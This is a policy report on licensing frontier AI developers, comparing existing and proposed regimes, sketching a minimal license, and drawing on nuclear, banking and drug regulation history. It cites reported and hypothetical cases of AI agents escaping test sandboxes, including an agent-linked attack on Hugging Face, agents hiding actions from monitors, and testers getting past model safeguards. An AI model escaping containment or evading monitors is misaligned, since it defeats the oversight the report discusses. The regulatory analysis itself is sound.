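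These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, even though the EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

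The Commission can remove a model from the market, which is one of the strongest powers of a licensing authority, but it has to find a reason to do so.

### Disclosure and audits in three states

California's law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. They must also report serious incidents, within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will require similar frameworks and reports from January 2027, and Illinois adds an audit requirement.

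A developer largely chooses its own safety standard under these laws. It can be penalized for breaking its published promises or hiding an incident, but a weak promise is easier to keep. California's penalties are at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion. The laws do give outsiders information they could use to press for something stronger.

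Two California bills from 2025 deal with the people who would check developers' claims. SB 813, as introduced, would have the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. This resembles Ball's scheme for private governance, and it too would let developers choose a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enroll with the state and would set standards for their conduct and independence. Neither bill as introduced would require a license to develop a model, though AB 1405 would regulate auditors somewhat as states regulate other professions.

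Congress could still override state laws. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only less stringent state AI laws, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by December 1.

| System | Trigger | Decision-maker | Published criteria | Power to stop | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | NSA director decides coverage; unclear who clears a release | No | None in the order | None announced |
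| US export-control letter, June 2026 | Commerce Department's concern about named models | Commerce Department | None for these models | Yes, for foreign access; in practice it stopped everyone's | Limited court challenge |
| White House accord | Company signs | Company and its board, with an outside auditor | One page of general commitments | No government power | None needed |
| China | Public service able to influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, mostly about content | Yes, before and after launch | General administrative procedures |
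| EU | General-purpose model on the EU market; more duties for systemic risk | European Commission | Yes | Yes, but no approval before release | EU courts |
| California, New York, Illinois | Compute, with heavier duties above a revenue threshold | No one approves releases; the state can seek penalties | Yes, for disclosure and reporting | No approval power | Courts, in penalty cases |

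## What a minimal first license would require

Members of Congress introduced several bills on advanced AI in 2025 and 2026, and companies and advocacy groups have published their own plans. In September a bipartisan group of ten House members urged their leaders to fast-track the pending bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors have to decide what to reintroduce. Most of the proposals include some elements of a license, but few would require a company to get permission before proceeding.

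### What the current proposals would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would first stop most frontier development, then require permission. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The act would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The House bill generally sets the threshold for an advanced system at 10^25 FLOP, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports.

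The sponsors say the pause would hold companies to what they have already said. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites past statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would stop or delay development if safeguards fell behind. But the pause has no fixed end, so a president could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fill the department's posts.

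The permanent ban on superintelligence is also hard to define. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which some released models arguably do. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the definition they announced with the bill covers systems that exceed human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

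Other proposals would require a test before release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would forbid companies from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP unless they complied with a federal testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day. According to LegisLetter, the program would include classified tests and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. This is a license only if the government can withhold clearance after seeing the results, since a company could comply with the program without passing the tests. Senator Adam Schiff's proposal, by contrast, would require approval.

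OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) rules out such a veto. Once CAISI, the government's testing center, had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments", and the company could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI argues that developers should remain responsible for their own decisions. Anthropic's chief executive goes further, arguing that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has called for a minimum safety standard that developers must meet before they build or release a system. That would amount to a license at both stages if an authority had to confirm that the developer met the standard.

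The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to register, though its wording resembles a license. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. But the statement only identifies the company, its offices, its owners and its contact people, and the Commerce Department doesn't have to approve it. The bill would license only evaluators. A "very large" developer would have to hire a licensed evaluator, which would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

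The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, internal use or deployment of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Early signs like the ones at OpenAI in May and June 2026 would probably not have supported such a finding. The FRONTIER Act would make this the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent another order like the one Anthropic received in June, although an official could give a different reason.

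The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown after an incident such as a model resisting its operators or causing at least ten deaths. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill's text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI told the public about its role in the attack. The bill also excludes incidents that occur within "structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't apply to its agents.

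In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government set minimum safety standards and send examiners to each developer. Companies would not need permission to proceed. But if a company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would have to halt until they resolved the dispute, which comes close to requiring a license in those cases.

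| Proposal | Permission in advance | Who can stop a model | On what finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, for deployment, after a pause on development | Department of Artificial Intelligence | The system is superintelligent or breaks the department's rules |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compliance with federal testing before deployment | Enforcement through daily fines | Deployment without compliance |
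| FRONTIER Act | No, only a yearly filing | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Homeland Security Secretary | A listed incident has occurred outside structured testing |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No, but an evaluation before release | CAISI has no such power | None |
| ARI's blueprint | No | Senior officials, then a court | Present or imminent severe harm |

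### Eight parts of a first version

The license below combines elements of these proposals and the designs discussed earlier. No legislator has introduced this combination, and its deadlines are illustrative.

1. A short public list of covered companies.
2. A license for each company, with named officers responsible for safety.
3. Notice to the agency before each large training run.
4. Fixed requirements for protecting model weights and containing agents.
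5. Set tests of each new frontier model by an outside evaluator.
6. Incident reports within 72 hours.
7. A power to suspend activities, with prompt court review.
8. A date by which the agency must revise the requirements.

Only the second part is strictly a permission, and it would cover training, internal use and release. A licensed company could start a training run after giving notice and release a model after the outside tests, without waiting for approval each time. The other duties would be conditions of its license.

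A law could impose most of these conditions without a license, as ARI's plan does. But a license would require a company with poor security to fix it before getting permission to start. It would also make it easier for the government to act after a breach. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent before using its emergency power, while a licensing agency could stop tests in a leaky sandbox because the company had broken a condition.

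### Companies, officers and training notices

The agency would list any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or had spent more than $1 billion on AI development in the past year. It could quickly exempt a company that posed little danger. ARI uses the same compute threshold but covers only companies that have also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. With a list, companies would know whether they were covered, and the agency's first task would be small. Accountants can already check spending, and engineers can already estimate compute. The list would miss a small company that distilled a leading model. A later version could cover such companies with a test of capability, which ARI also wants the regulator to adopt eventually.

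Each applicant would name one officer for security and one for testing, and give both the authority to stop a run. Otherwise, a warning may pass between teams without anyone having to act on it. ARI would also require a named officer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would list contact people in its filing, but auditors would assess how much authority it gives senior staff. The agency would check the officers' experience and whether the company had enough money and people to do what it promised. Bank regulators have long made similar judgments, though nobody has shown that such judgments predict safe AI development. Existing developers would get a provisional license when they filed, so that the law didn't shut down the industry on its first day. British regulators do something similar when they authorize a bank that is still being set up, with restrictions.

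Thirty days before a training run above 10^26 FLOP, the company would tell the agency how much compute it planned to use, where it would train the model and what it expected the model to be able to do. Examiners could then check security before training finished. None of the three House bills requires such a notice for each run, so this requirement has less support in Congress than the others. It is practical, because companies had to report on training runs under President Biden's order. The company would not have to wait for a reply before starting. If such forecasts proved accurate, a later version of the license could require approval based on them.

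### Security, containment and outside tests

Developers would have to meet minimum standards for security and containment from the start, because a stolen or escaped model can do harm before any release. OpenAI supports mandatory protection for unreleased model weights, and the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish how they secure theirs.

To test weight security, hired attackers could try to steal a dummy file from the system that holds the real weights. Companies already commission similar tests of their networks. Passing would not show that the system could withstand a foreign intelligence service, so stricter standards for the most capable models would come later.

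Containment is a newer problem, but inspectors can already check whether agents have a route to the internet, whether they share storage, and how long staff take to stop every copy. The first version could require an inventory of running models, a shutdown drill twice a year, and a test of the sandbox before any experiment with reduced safeguards. The AI Kill Switch Act would support the shutdown requirement. A later version would address how to contain a model that hides its actions from its monitors.

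The tests of dangerous capabilities would have no general pass mark at first, because a good result may just mean that the evaluator missed something. The evaluator would follow a published list of tests and send the results to the company and the agency at the same time. Outside testing has broad support. ARI wants the government to do it at first because it thinks there is no healthy market of private evaluators yet. In the minimal version, CAISI could run some of the tests and private evaluators could run the rest. The agency would choose the evaluator, and developers would pay into a fund, as ARI also proposes for examination fees. A later version could add pass marks for particular dangers once the tests proved reliable.

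After the evaluator's report, the company would wait 14 days before releasing the model through its own service. The agency could use that time to read the report and, in a serious case, issue an emergency order. The wait would be 60 days for published weights, which nobody can recall.

### Reports, suspension and revision

Incident reporting is probably the easiest part to agree on. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a separate bill for it in June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The disagreements are about scope and speed. OpenAI's blueprint, published six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, would have companies report critical incidents "involving deployed models", wording that would probably have excluded its research model. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days to report. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours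 and covers internal use, but leaves "loss of control" undefined.

The minimal license would use the 72-hour reporting limit and list a few events that companies must report even if nobody gets hurt, such as an agent reaching a forbidden network or taking control of a test system. Companies can already report such events, provided their staff recognize them. The agency could add less obvious warning signs to the list after reading the first reports.

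If a company broke a license condition, the agency could suspend the activity concerned after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem. If there were an immediate threat of serious harm, the agency could order a halt at once for seven days, and only a judge could extend the order. ARI would allow 72 hours before the government must ask a court. That protects companies better, but three days could include a weekend, and the government would need time to prepare its evidence. The FRONTIER Act would keep a company from a judge for too long, because a first order could last up to 45 days and courts generally could not review it until the Secretary had issued a final one.

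The legal procedure could start immediately, although officials would have little experience deciding what counts as an immediate threat. A later version could define the term more precisely. Permanent revocation, including what happens to the weights, could also wait, as long as a suspension could last until the company complied.

Two years after issuing the first licenses, the agency would have to publish revised requirements and explain why it kept, dropped or added each one. The old requirements would stay in force until the new ones took effect, so a missed deadline wouldn't leave companies unregulated. ARI would review standards on a fixed cycle and end the system after nine years unless Congress renewed it. It would allow changes to the standards only if they didn't reduce safety. A first version needs more freedom than that to remove tests that turn out to be useless. The agency could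 make the first revision through ordinary rulemaking, but Congress would decide whether to require permission for each training run or release.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned in Reason that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies meet without trying to exceed. A license with few requirements is especially open to this criticism. Keeping developers liable for harm would help, since a company could not defend itself merely by pointing to its license. ARI opposes immunity for developers who comply, and OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability. Even with liability, customers may take a license as a guarantee of safety, so the agency should publish what it did not test.

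### One developer's first year

Suppose the law takes effect on January 1 and covers Tern, an invented company that spends $2 billion a year on AI. Tern applies on January 20 and gets a provisional license that day. It may continue its ordinary work but may not test agents with reduced safeguards until an evaluator has checked its sandbox.

In February, examiners learn that the head of product can overrule Tern's testing officer. They require the company to give the testing officer the final decision on stopping a test. Hired attackers then copy part of a dummy weights file through a former contractor's account. Tern closes that account and 300 similar ones, withstands a second attempt in March and gets its full license on April 15.

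On May 1, Tern gives notice of a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Tern will use 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, and expects to run them at 40 percent of full speed. At the resulting 4 × 10^19 operations per second, the run will take about 87 days. It starts on June 1 and ends in late August. Tern doesn't need the agency's consent, but an examiner visits the data center in July.

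In September, Tern wants to measure how well the new model can break into computers. The evaluator first puts 1,000 agents in the sandbox, some with impossible tasks like the ones OpenAI's agents had. On September 14, several reach the internet through a server that distributes software updates. They do no damage before staff stop them.

Tern must report this by September 17. It argues that the fault is minor and that it can repair the server in two days. Without the license it could then resume, as OpenAI did in July 2026, but the license requires it to pass the containment test first. In the meantime, it may continue tests that leave the safeguards on.

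The company gives each agent a separate copy of the software it needs, disconnects the update server and adds an alarm. On October 12 the evaluator runs another 1,000 agents, and none gets out. If each agent had an independent 0.3 percent chance of escaping, the chance of no escapes would be 0.997^1000, or about 5 percent. The true rate is therefore probably below 0.3 percent, but at that rate an experiment with 20,000 agents would still produce 60 escapes. The attempts also aren't really independent, since one agent can tell the others what it has found. The agency therefore limits Tern to 2,000 agents at a time for the next two months and requires someone who can stop them all to be on duty.

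The hacking tests begin four weeks late. On November 9, the evaluator reports that the model finds software flaws much faster than Tern's previous model, and that testers got past its safeguards after four days. The law sets no pass mark for either result, so Tern has to decide what to do while the agency considers an emergency order. Tern blocks the method the testers used, gives major software companies early access and shows the evaluator that the fix works. The agency takes no action, and Tern releases the model through its website on November 30. It would have had to wait until January 8 to publish the weights.

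The agency might have been wrong to allow the release, because the testers could have missed another way past the safeguards. A license that required approval for each model would have given the agency a clearer chance to refuse, but the agency would have had to decide based on the same evidence.

### How many people the agency would need

A rough staffing estimate could assume eight covered companies, three new frontier models per company each year, and 44 working weeks per employee. Six resident examiners per company would match the number of METR staff working inside Anthropic. The other assumptions are guesses about how long the work would take.

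| Work | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Resident examiners | 6 at each of 8 companies | 48 |
| First applications | 5 people for 3 months on each | 10 |
| Security and containment tests | 2 a year per company, 6 people for 6 weeks each | 13 |
| Model evaluations | 24 a year, 8 people for 5 weeks each | 22 |
| Incident desk | 2 people on duty at all hours | 10 |
| Lawyers and rule writers | Fixed number | 25 |
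| Managers and support staff | A quarter of the total above | 32 |
| Total | | 160 |

With five companies and four examiners at each, the total falls to about 100 people. With ten companies, ten examiners at each and six models per company a year, it rises to about 270. Outside evaluators could supply some of these people.

At $350,000 each in pay and overhead, 160 people would cost $56 million a year, or $7 million per company. That is 0.7 percent of a developer's budget if it spends $1 billion a year on AI. Computing for the tests would cost extra. Fees could cover both staff and computing, as the FRONTIER Act's fees would cover its registration system.

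Finding qualified staff may be harder than finding the money to pay them. OpenAI suggests competitive salaries, faster hiring and temporary government posts for industry experts, while ARI suggests using the special pay authorities of a national laboratory. The temporary posts would need rules about which companies these experts could examine and where they could work next. ARI would restrict such job moves and rotate the examination teams.

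The workload would also be uneven. Reviewing eight first applications would take an average of ten full-time staff over the year, but if all eight companies applied in January, the agency would need 40 reviewers at once. Provisional licenses would let it spread the reviews over several months. It could review the companies with the weakest security first and keep the restriction on tests with reduced safeguards in place for the others until it reviewed them too.

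## How earlier licensing regimes began and were revised

The minimal license would come with a revision date. Most earlier licensing laws had no such date, and governments changed them when events or critics forced them to. The histories of reactor licensing, bank capital rules, drug approval and the EU's AI Act suggest how long such changes can take.

### Reactors: a permit before proof of safety

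Congress first let private companies own reactors in 1954. It acted quickly, mostly because officials feared the Soviet Union or Britain would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: continuing the weapons program, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. In the official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that one agency could not do all three well.

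The first rules for nuclear reactors were sparse because nobody knew enough to write detailed ones. Engineers were unsure how radiation would affect reactor materials or how long steel would last under stress. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) also wanted companies to try different designs, so it set few general standards and judged each application separately. A company could get a construction permit without final safety data if there was "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant without undue risk.

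In January 1956 a group of utilities, the Power Reactor Development Company, applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder makes more fuel than it uses, and engineers had far less experience with breeders than with water-cooled reactors. The AEC's advisory committee reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely at that site. In June, while the application was under review, the AEC's chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the committee's report and granted the permit in August by three votes to one. One commissioner in the majority admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily grant such a permit, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

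Congress reacted within about a year. In 1957 it wrote the advisory committee into law, made the committee's reports on license applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because the same bill had the government cover up to $500 million of claims after an accident, which the AEC badly wanted.

Labor unions meanwhile challenged the permit. *Atomic Energy Law*, a Michigan Law Review article, recounts that the AEC affirmed it in 1959 and an appeals court then set it aside. The U.S. Supreme Court restored it in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), holding that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure. The AEC could allow construction if it had reasonable assurance that a reactor of that general type could operate safely at the site, and make its definitive safety finding when the company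 applied to operate. Justice William O. Douglas argued in dissent that once the company had spent millions, momentum would be on its side. The reactor, Fermi 1, started up in 1963, and some of its fuel melted in 1966, injuring no one.

Douglas's objection would apply equally to an AI law that licensed training first and release later.

The AEC was soon overwhelmed. Between 1965 and 1970 its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent and its regulatory staff by about 50 percent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. Utilities were also ordering much larger plants. By the time the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey began operating in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors.

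Engineers had expected a reactor's containment building to hold even if the core melted. Larger reactors undermined that assumption, and in 1967 an AEC task force found that containment might fail in some accidents. Safety now depended on the emergency cooling system. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The test equipment differed greatly from a real reactor, so the result was a warning but did not prove that the systems would fail. The AEC tried to keep the result quiet and issued interim rules in June 1971. Hearings on those rules took 135 days and led to only small, though important, changes.

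Congressional staff considered a separate safety regulator after the 1956 dispute but advised against it, mainly because it would struggle to recruit. Congress split the AEC in 1974. Critics had attacked its double role for years, but the energy crisis also contributed to the split, because President Nixon wanted an agency that would concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was four years old when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held and very little radioactivity escaped. Regulators had worried mostly about breaks in large pipes. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the information together.

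The NRC stopped granting operating licenses and did not issue another full-power license until August 1980. It tightened operator training, expanded its resident inspections, created an office to study reports from operating plants, and required evacuation plans for the area within ten miles of each reactor. The evacuation rule was hard to apply to plants whose sites regulators had approved years earlier. New York State refused to help plan an evacuation around the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the plant never operated commercially.

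### Bank capital: simple weights and ways around them

In the early 1980s Latin American governments struggled to repay their debts, and supervisors worried that large banks had too little capital to absorb the losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, published a draft standard in December 1987 and a final one in July 1988. Banks had until the end of 1992 to hold capital equal to 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets.

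Basel I used only a few risk weights, so an ordinary business loan counted in full whether the borrower was thriving or close to bankruptcy. The standard also covered only credit risk, the danger that borrowers won't repay. It left out losses from falling market prices and did not require banks to hold enough cash to survive a run.

The weights gave banks a reason to take risks that the standard did not measure. Suppose a bank lends $100 million each to a strong company and a weak one. Each loan requires $8 million of capital, but the weak company pays more interest, so the bank earns more per dollar of capital by selling the strong loan and making another weak one. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues examined this kind of shift in a review for the Basel Committee.

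A bank could also sell loans while keeping most of their risk. For example, it might sell a $100 million bundle of loans and promise to cover the first $5 million of losses. If it expected losses of about $1 million, it would still bear nearly all the likely cost. Even if regulators demanded a dollar of capital for every dollar of that promise, the requirement would fall from $8 million to $5 million. The accord thus gave banks another reason to securitize loans, or repackage them for investors, but Americans were already securitizing mortgages in the 1970s. Euromoney's *Regulatory arbitrage let the games begin* therefore goes too far in claiming that the securitization business would not exist without such maneuvers.

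The Basel Committee always intended to revise the accord. In 1996 it added a requirement for market risk and let banks calculate it with their own models. In 1999 it proposed a full replacement, and it published Basel II in 2004 after almost six years of work. Basel II matched capital more closely to risk, partly by letting large banks use their own estimates of loan risk as well. Ward (2002), in *The Supervisory Approach*, agreed that fixed rules become obsolete as the world changes, but criticized the move toward relying on banks' estimates.

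Banks entered the 2008 financial crisis with too much debt and too little cash. Basel II was not solely to blame, because it had only recently taken effect in Europe and American banks had barely begun to use it. But the crisis damaged confidence in the whole method. Investors stopped trusting the capital ratios that banks reported, and the committee found worrying differences in how banks calculated them.

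The committee agreed on Basel III in December 2010, 27 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and completed it in 2017. Basel III required banks to hold more and better capital, and enough cash to survive 30 days of stress. It also brought back a cruder measure, a minimum ratio of capital to total assets that ignores risk weights, and limited how far a bank's own models could reduce its capital requirement.

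The text of the Basel accord on bank capital grew from about 30 pages in 1988 to almost 350 in Basel II, and Basel III added hundreds more. Yet some of the original risk weights lasted, including those that American banks still use for ordinary business loans and many mortgages.

### Drugs: two disasters and a bill that was waiting

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 let the federal government act against adulterated and mislabeled drugs that were already on sale, but it did not require anyone to test a drug before selling it. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the law's ban on false labels did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress amended the law the next year to cover these claims, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to deceive.

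Reformers introduced a bill to replace the 1906 Food and Drugs Act in 1933, and Congress was still debating it in the fall of 1937, when a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of an antibacterial drug. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and had tested the mixture for taste but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, though they could go ahead if the FDA did not object by a deadline.

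The next disaster involved thalidomide, a sedative that many doctors gave to pregnant women. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the company for more data, and the drug never went on general sale. The 1938 law had therefore mostly worked, but the company had given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors, and some American children were harmed.

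Congress responded to the thalidomide disaster in 1962 by ending automatic approval of new drugs and tightening control of drug trials. It also required proof that a drug worked, a requirement that had little to do with thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, at first because of high prices, and already had a bill, which the disaster helped to pass.

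Better science also made the new requirement possible. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulation depended heavily on advances in pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials. In 1906 Congress could not have required trials that researchers did not yet know how to run. Some later changes came without a disaster. The FDA now approves many drugs on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, and European regulators gradually adopted stricter standards closer to the American ones.

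The FDA also had to review more than 3,000 drug products it had let onto the market under the 1938 law. It finished in the 1980s and found that over 1,000 were not effective.

### The EU's AI Act: amended before its main duties applied

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI mostly by its intended use, such as screening job applicants or controlling a medical device. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so it fitted the draft badly. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the EU "scrambled" to change the law, according to CSIS, and lawmakers added a chapter for general-purpose models.

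That chapter states broad duties and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The code was due in May 2025 but came out on July 10, about three weeks before the duties began. Developers had little time to prepare, but the duties started on schedule.

The rules for high-risk uses, which had been in the draft from the start, were delayed because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show compliance. The National Law Review reported that an amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of these duties was due to start. It moved the start from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

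A law that depends on unfinished standards needs a fallback. The EU had to pass a new law to avoid enforcing duties that companies did not know how to meet. It could instead have written a few simple requirements into the original act, to apply until the standards were ready.

### How often revision came in time

The table lists the main revisions and leaves out smaller amendments.

| Regime | Revision | Years since previous entry or first version | What prompted it |
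|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors (1954) | 1957: public hearings and safety reports | 3 | Dispute over the Lake Erie permit |
| Reactors | 1974: separate safety regulator | 17 | Distrust of the AEC and the energy crisis |
| Reactors | 1979–80: training, inspection and emergency plans | 5 | Three Mile Island |
| Bank capital (1988) | 1996: market risk | 8 | Gaps in the first version |
| Bank capital | 2004: Basel II | 8 | Crude weights and banks' use of them |
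| Bank capital | 2010: Basel III, completed in 2017 | 6 | Financial crisis |
| Drugs (1906) | 1938: evidence of safety before sale | 32 | Poisoned medicine |
| Drugs | 1962: approval and proof of effectiveness | 24 | Thalidomide |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 2026: postponed high-risk duties | 2 | Unfinished standards |

Four of the nine revisions followed a disaster, and those four include the biggest increases in what companies had to do. The median interval is eight years, which would be very slow for AI. OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018, eight years before GPT-6 Astra.

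The sample is also biased toward successful regimes. All four regimes still exist, and historians write about them partly because they changed. The first versions of two other American laws lasted about 40 years despite serious faults.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was too weak. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but could generally go ahead if the agency did not act within 90 days. About 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market without a safety review. To ban one, the EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and that no less burdensome rule would be enough. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, but a court overturned most of the ban in 1991. Congress did not strengthen the law until 2016. By then states were passing their own chemical rules, and the industry had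 come to prefer a stronger federal law to many different state laws.

Airline licensing had the opposite fault. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. It gave the existing airlines permanent rights and admitted no new companies to the main national routes before Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, so the existing airlines had good reason to defend the system.

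In both cases, the law favored chemicals or companies already on the market when it passed. An AI law that permanently exempted existing models, or gave existing developers licenses that never expired, could be as hard to change.

Carpenter and Ezell warn of a more basic limit to learning from experience, which is that the most severe risks, if they materialize, may create conditions that are hard to escape. American drug law became much stronger after a medicine killed about 100 people, as did reactor regulation after an accident that released little radioactivity. If the first AI disaster were far larger, there might be much less left to protect by the time Congress revised the law.

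## The argument for enacting a first version now

Some people want Congress to pass an AI law before any such disaster, even if the law is rough. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the fullest case in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes beyond recognition. He would write rules for "the dangers that are emerging today" and prepare to strengthen the rules quickly as new dangers appear. He concedes that a law passed in 2023 or 2024 might easily have missed the real risks, so Anthropic backed disclosure laws instead. He thinks the hacking abilities of Mythos changed that. Amodei sells the product he wants regulated, and his company could afford to comply. His plan also goes further than the minimal license, since it would let the government block a model's release.

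Others agree about the urgency. Knapp (2026) writes in *Congress needs an AI framework now* that "the time to act is now". Knapp was writing for the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for such laws. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) want decisive action from Congress, not the states.

On the other side, *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) advises governments to avoid overregulating for now and to spend heavily on learning how to regulate. Lawfare, a site on national security law, published a warning that "speed and volume are not virtues" in AI lawmaking. In 2023, after Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, Understanding AI published an argument against rushing.

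The case for a small licensing law now rests on four premises:

1. AI's abilities grow faster than Congress can legislate.
2. An agency learns how to regulate AI by doing it.
3. Congress and the agency can revise a small law as they learn.
4. The missing tests and standards won't appear just because Congress waits.

All four could be true and the conclusion still false, if the law did more harm than good before anyone revised it.

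### What three years could change

METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Estimates based on recent models are closer to four months. If Congress waits three years, that length would grow by a factor of 2^(36/7), or about 35, at the seven-month rate, and by 2^9, or 512, at the four-month rate. Starting from tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, models would reach tasks of about 14 working weeks at the slower rate and about four working years at the faster one.

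There are good reasons to doubt both figures. METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so nobody can check whether the trend is continuing. Models still fail half the time on tasks of the reported length, and most of the tasks are software problems with a clear right answer. Growth may slow when companies run short of chips, electricity or money. A 35-fold increase in how long a model can work also doesn't imply a 35-fold increase in danger.

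Congress would lag behind AI even if AI advanced much more slowly. It asked for new reactor rules in 2019, and they took effect in 2026. But rapid progress is also a reason to doubt that a law written today would suit the models of 2029. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated digital audio recorders shortly before people began copying music on personal computers. The Lawfare article adds that even deliberately general wording can fail. The Copyright Act of 1976 covers works in any medium "now known or later developed", and courts still struggle to apply it to AI.

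Rapid AI progress therefore supports passing a law early only if the law will remain useful as AI changes or someone can update it quickly. A duty to protect model weights should remain useful, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP probably won't, because efficient models trained with less compute can already do a great deal.

### What an agency learns by operating

An agency can't learn much about a company's failures if the company has no duty to disclose them. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw signs that agents had escaped their sandbox, and no regulator heard about it. An agency that received reports of such incidents from eight developers would learn which failures were common and which repairs lasted.

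Winter and Bullock agree that a government needs years to recruit experts, arrange secure testing and design flexible legal powers. They write that one that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably have missed its best chance to respond in proportion. They propose spending "an almost unlimited amount of money" on this capacity while placing almost no burden on companies.

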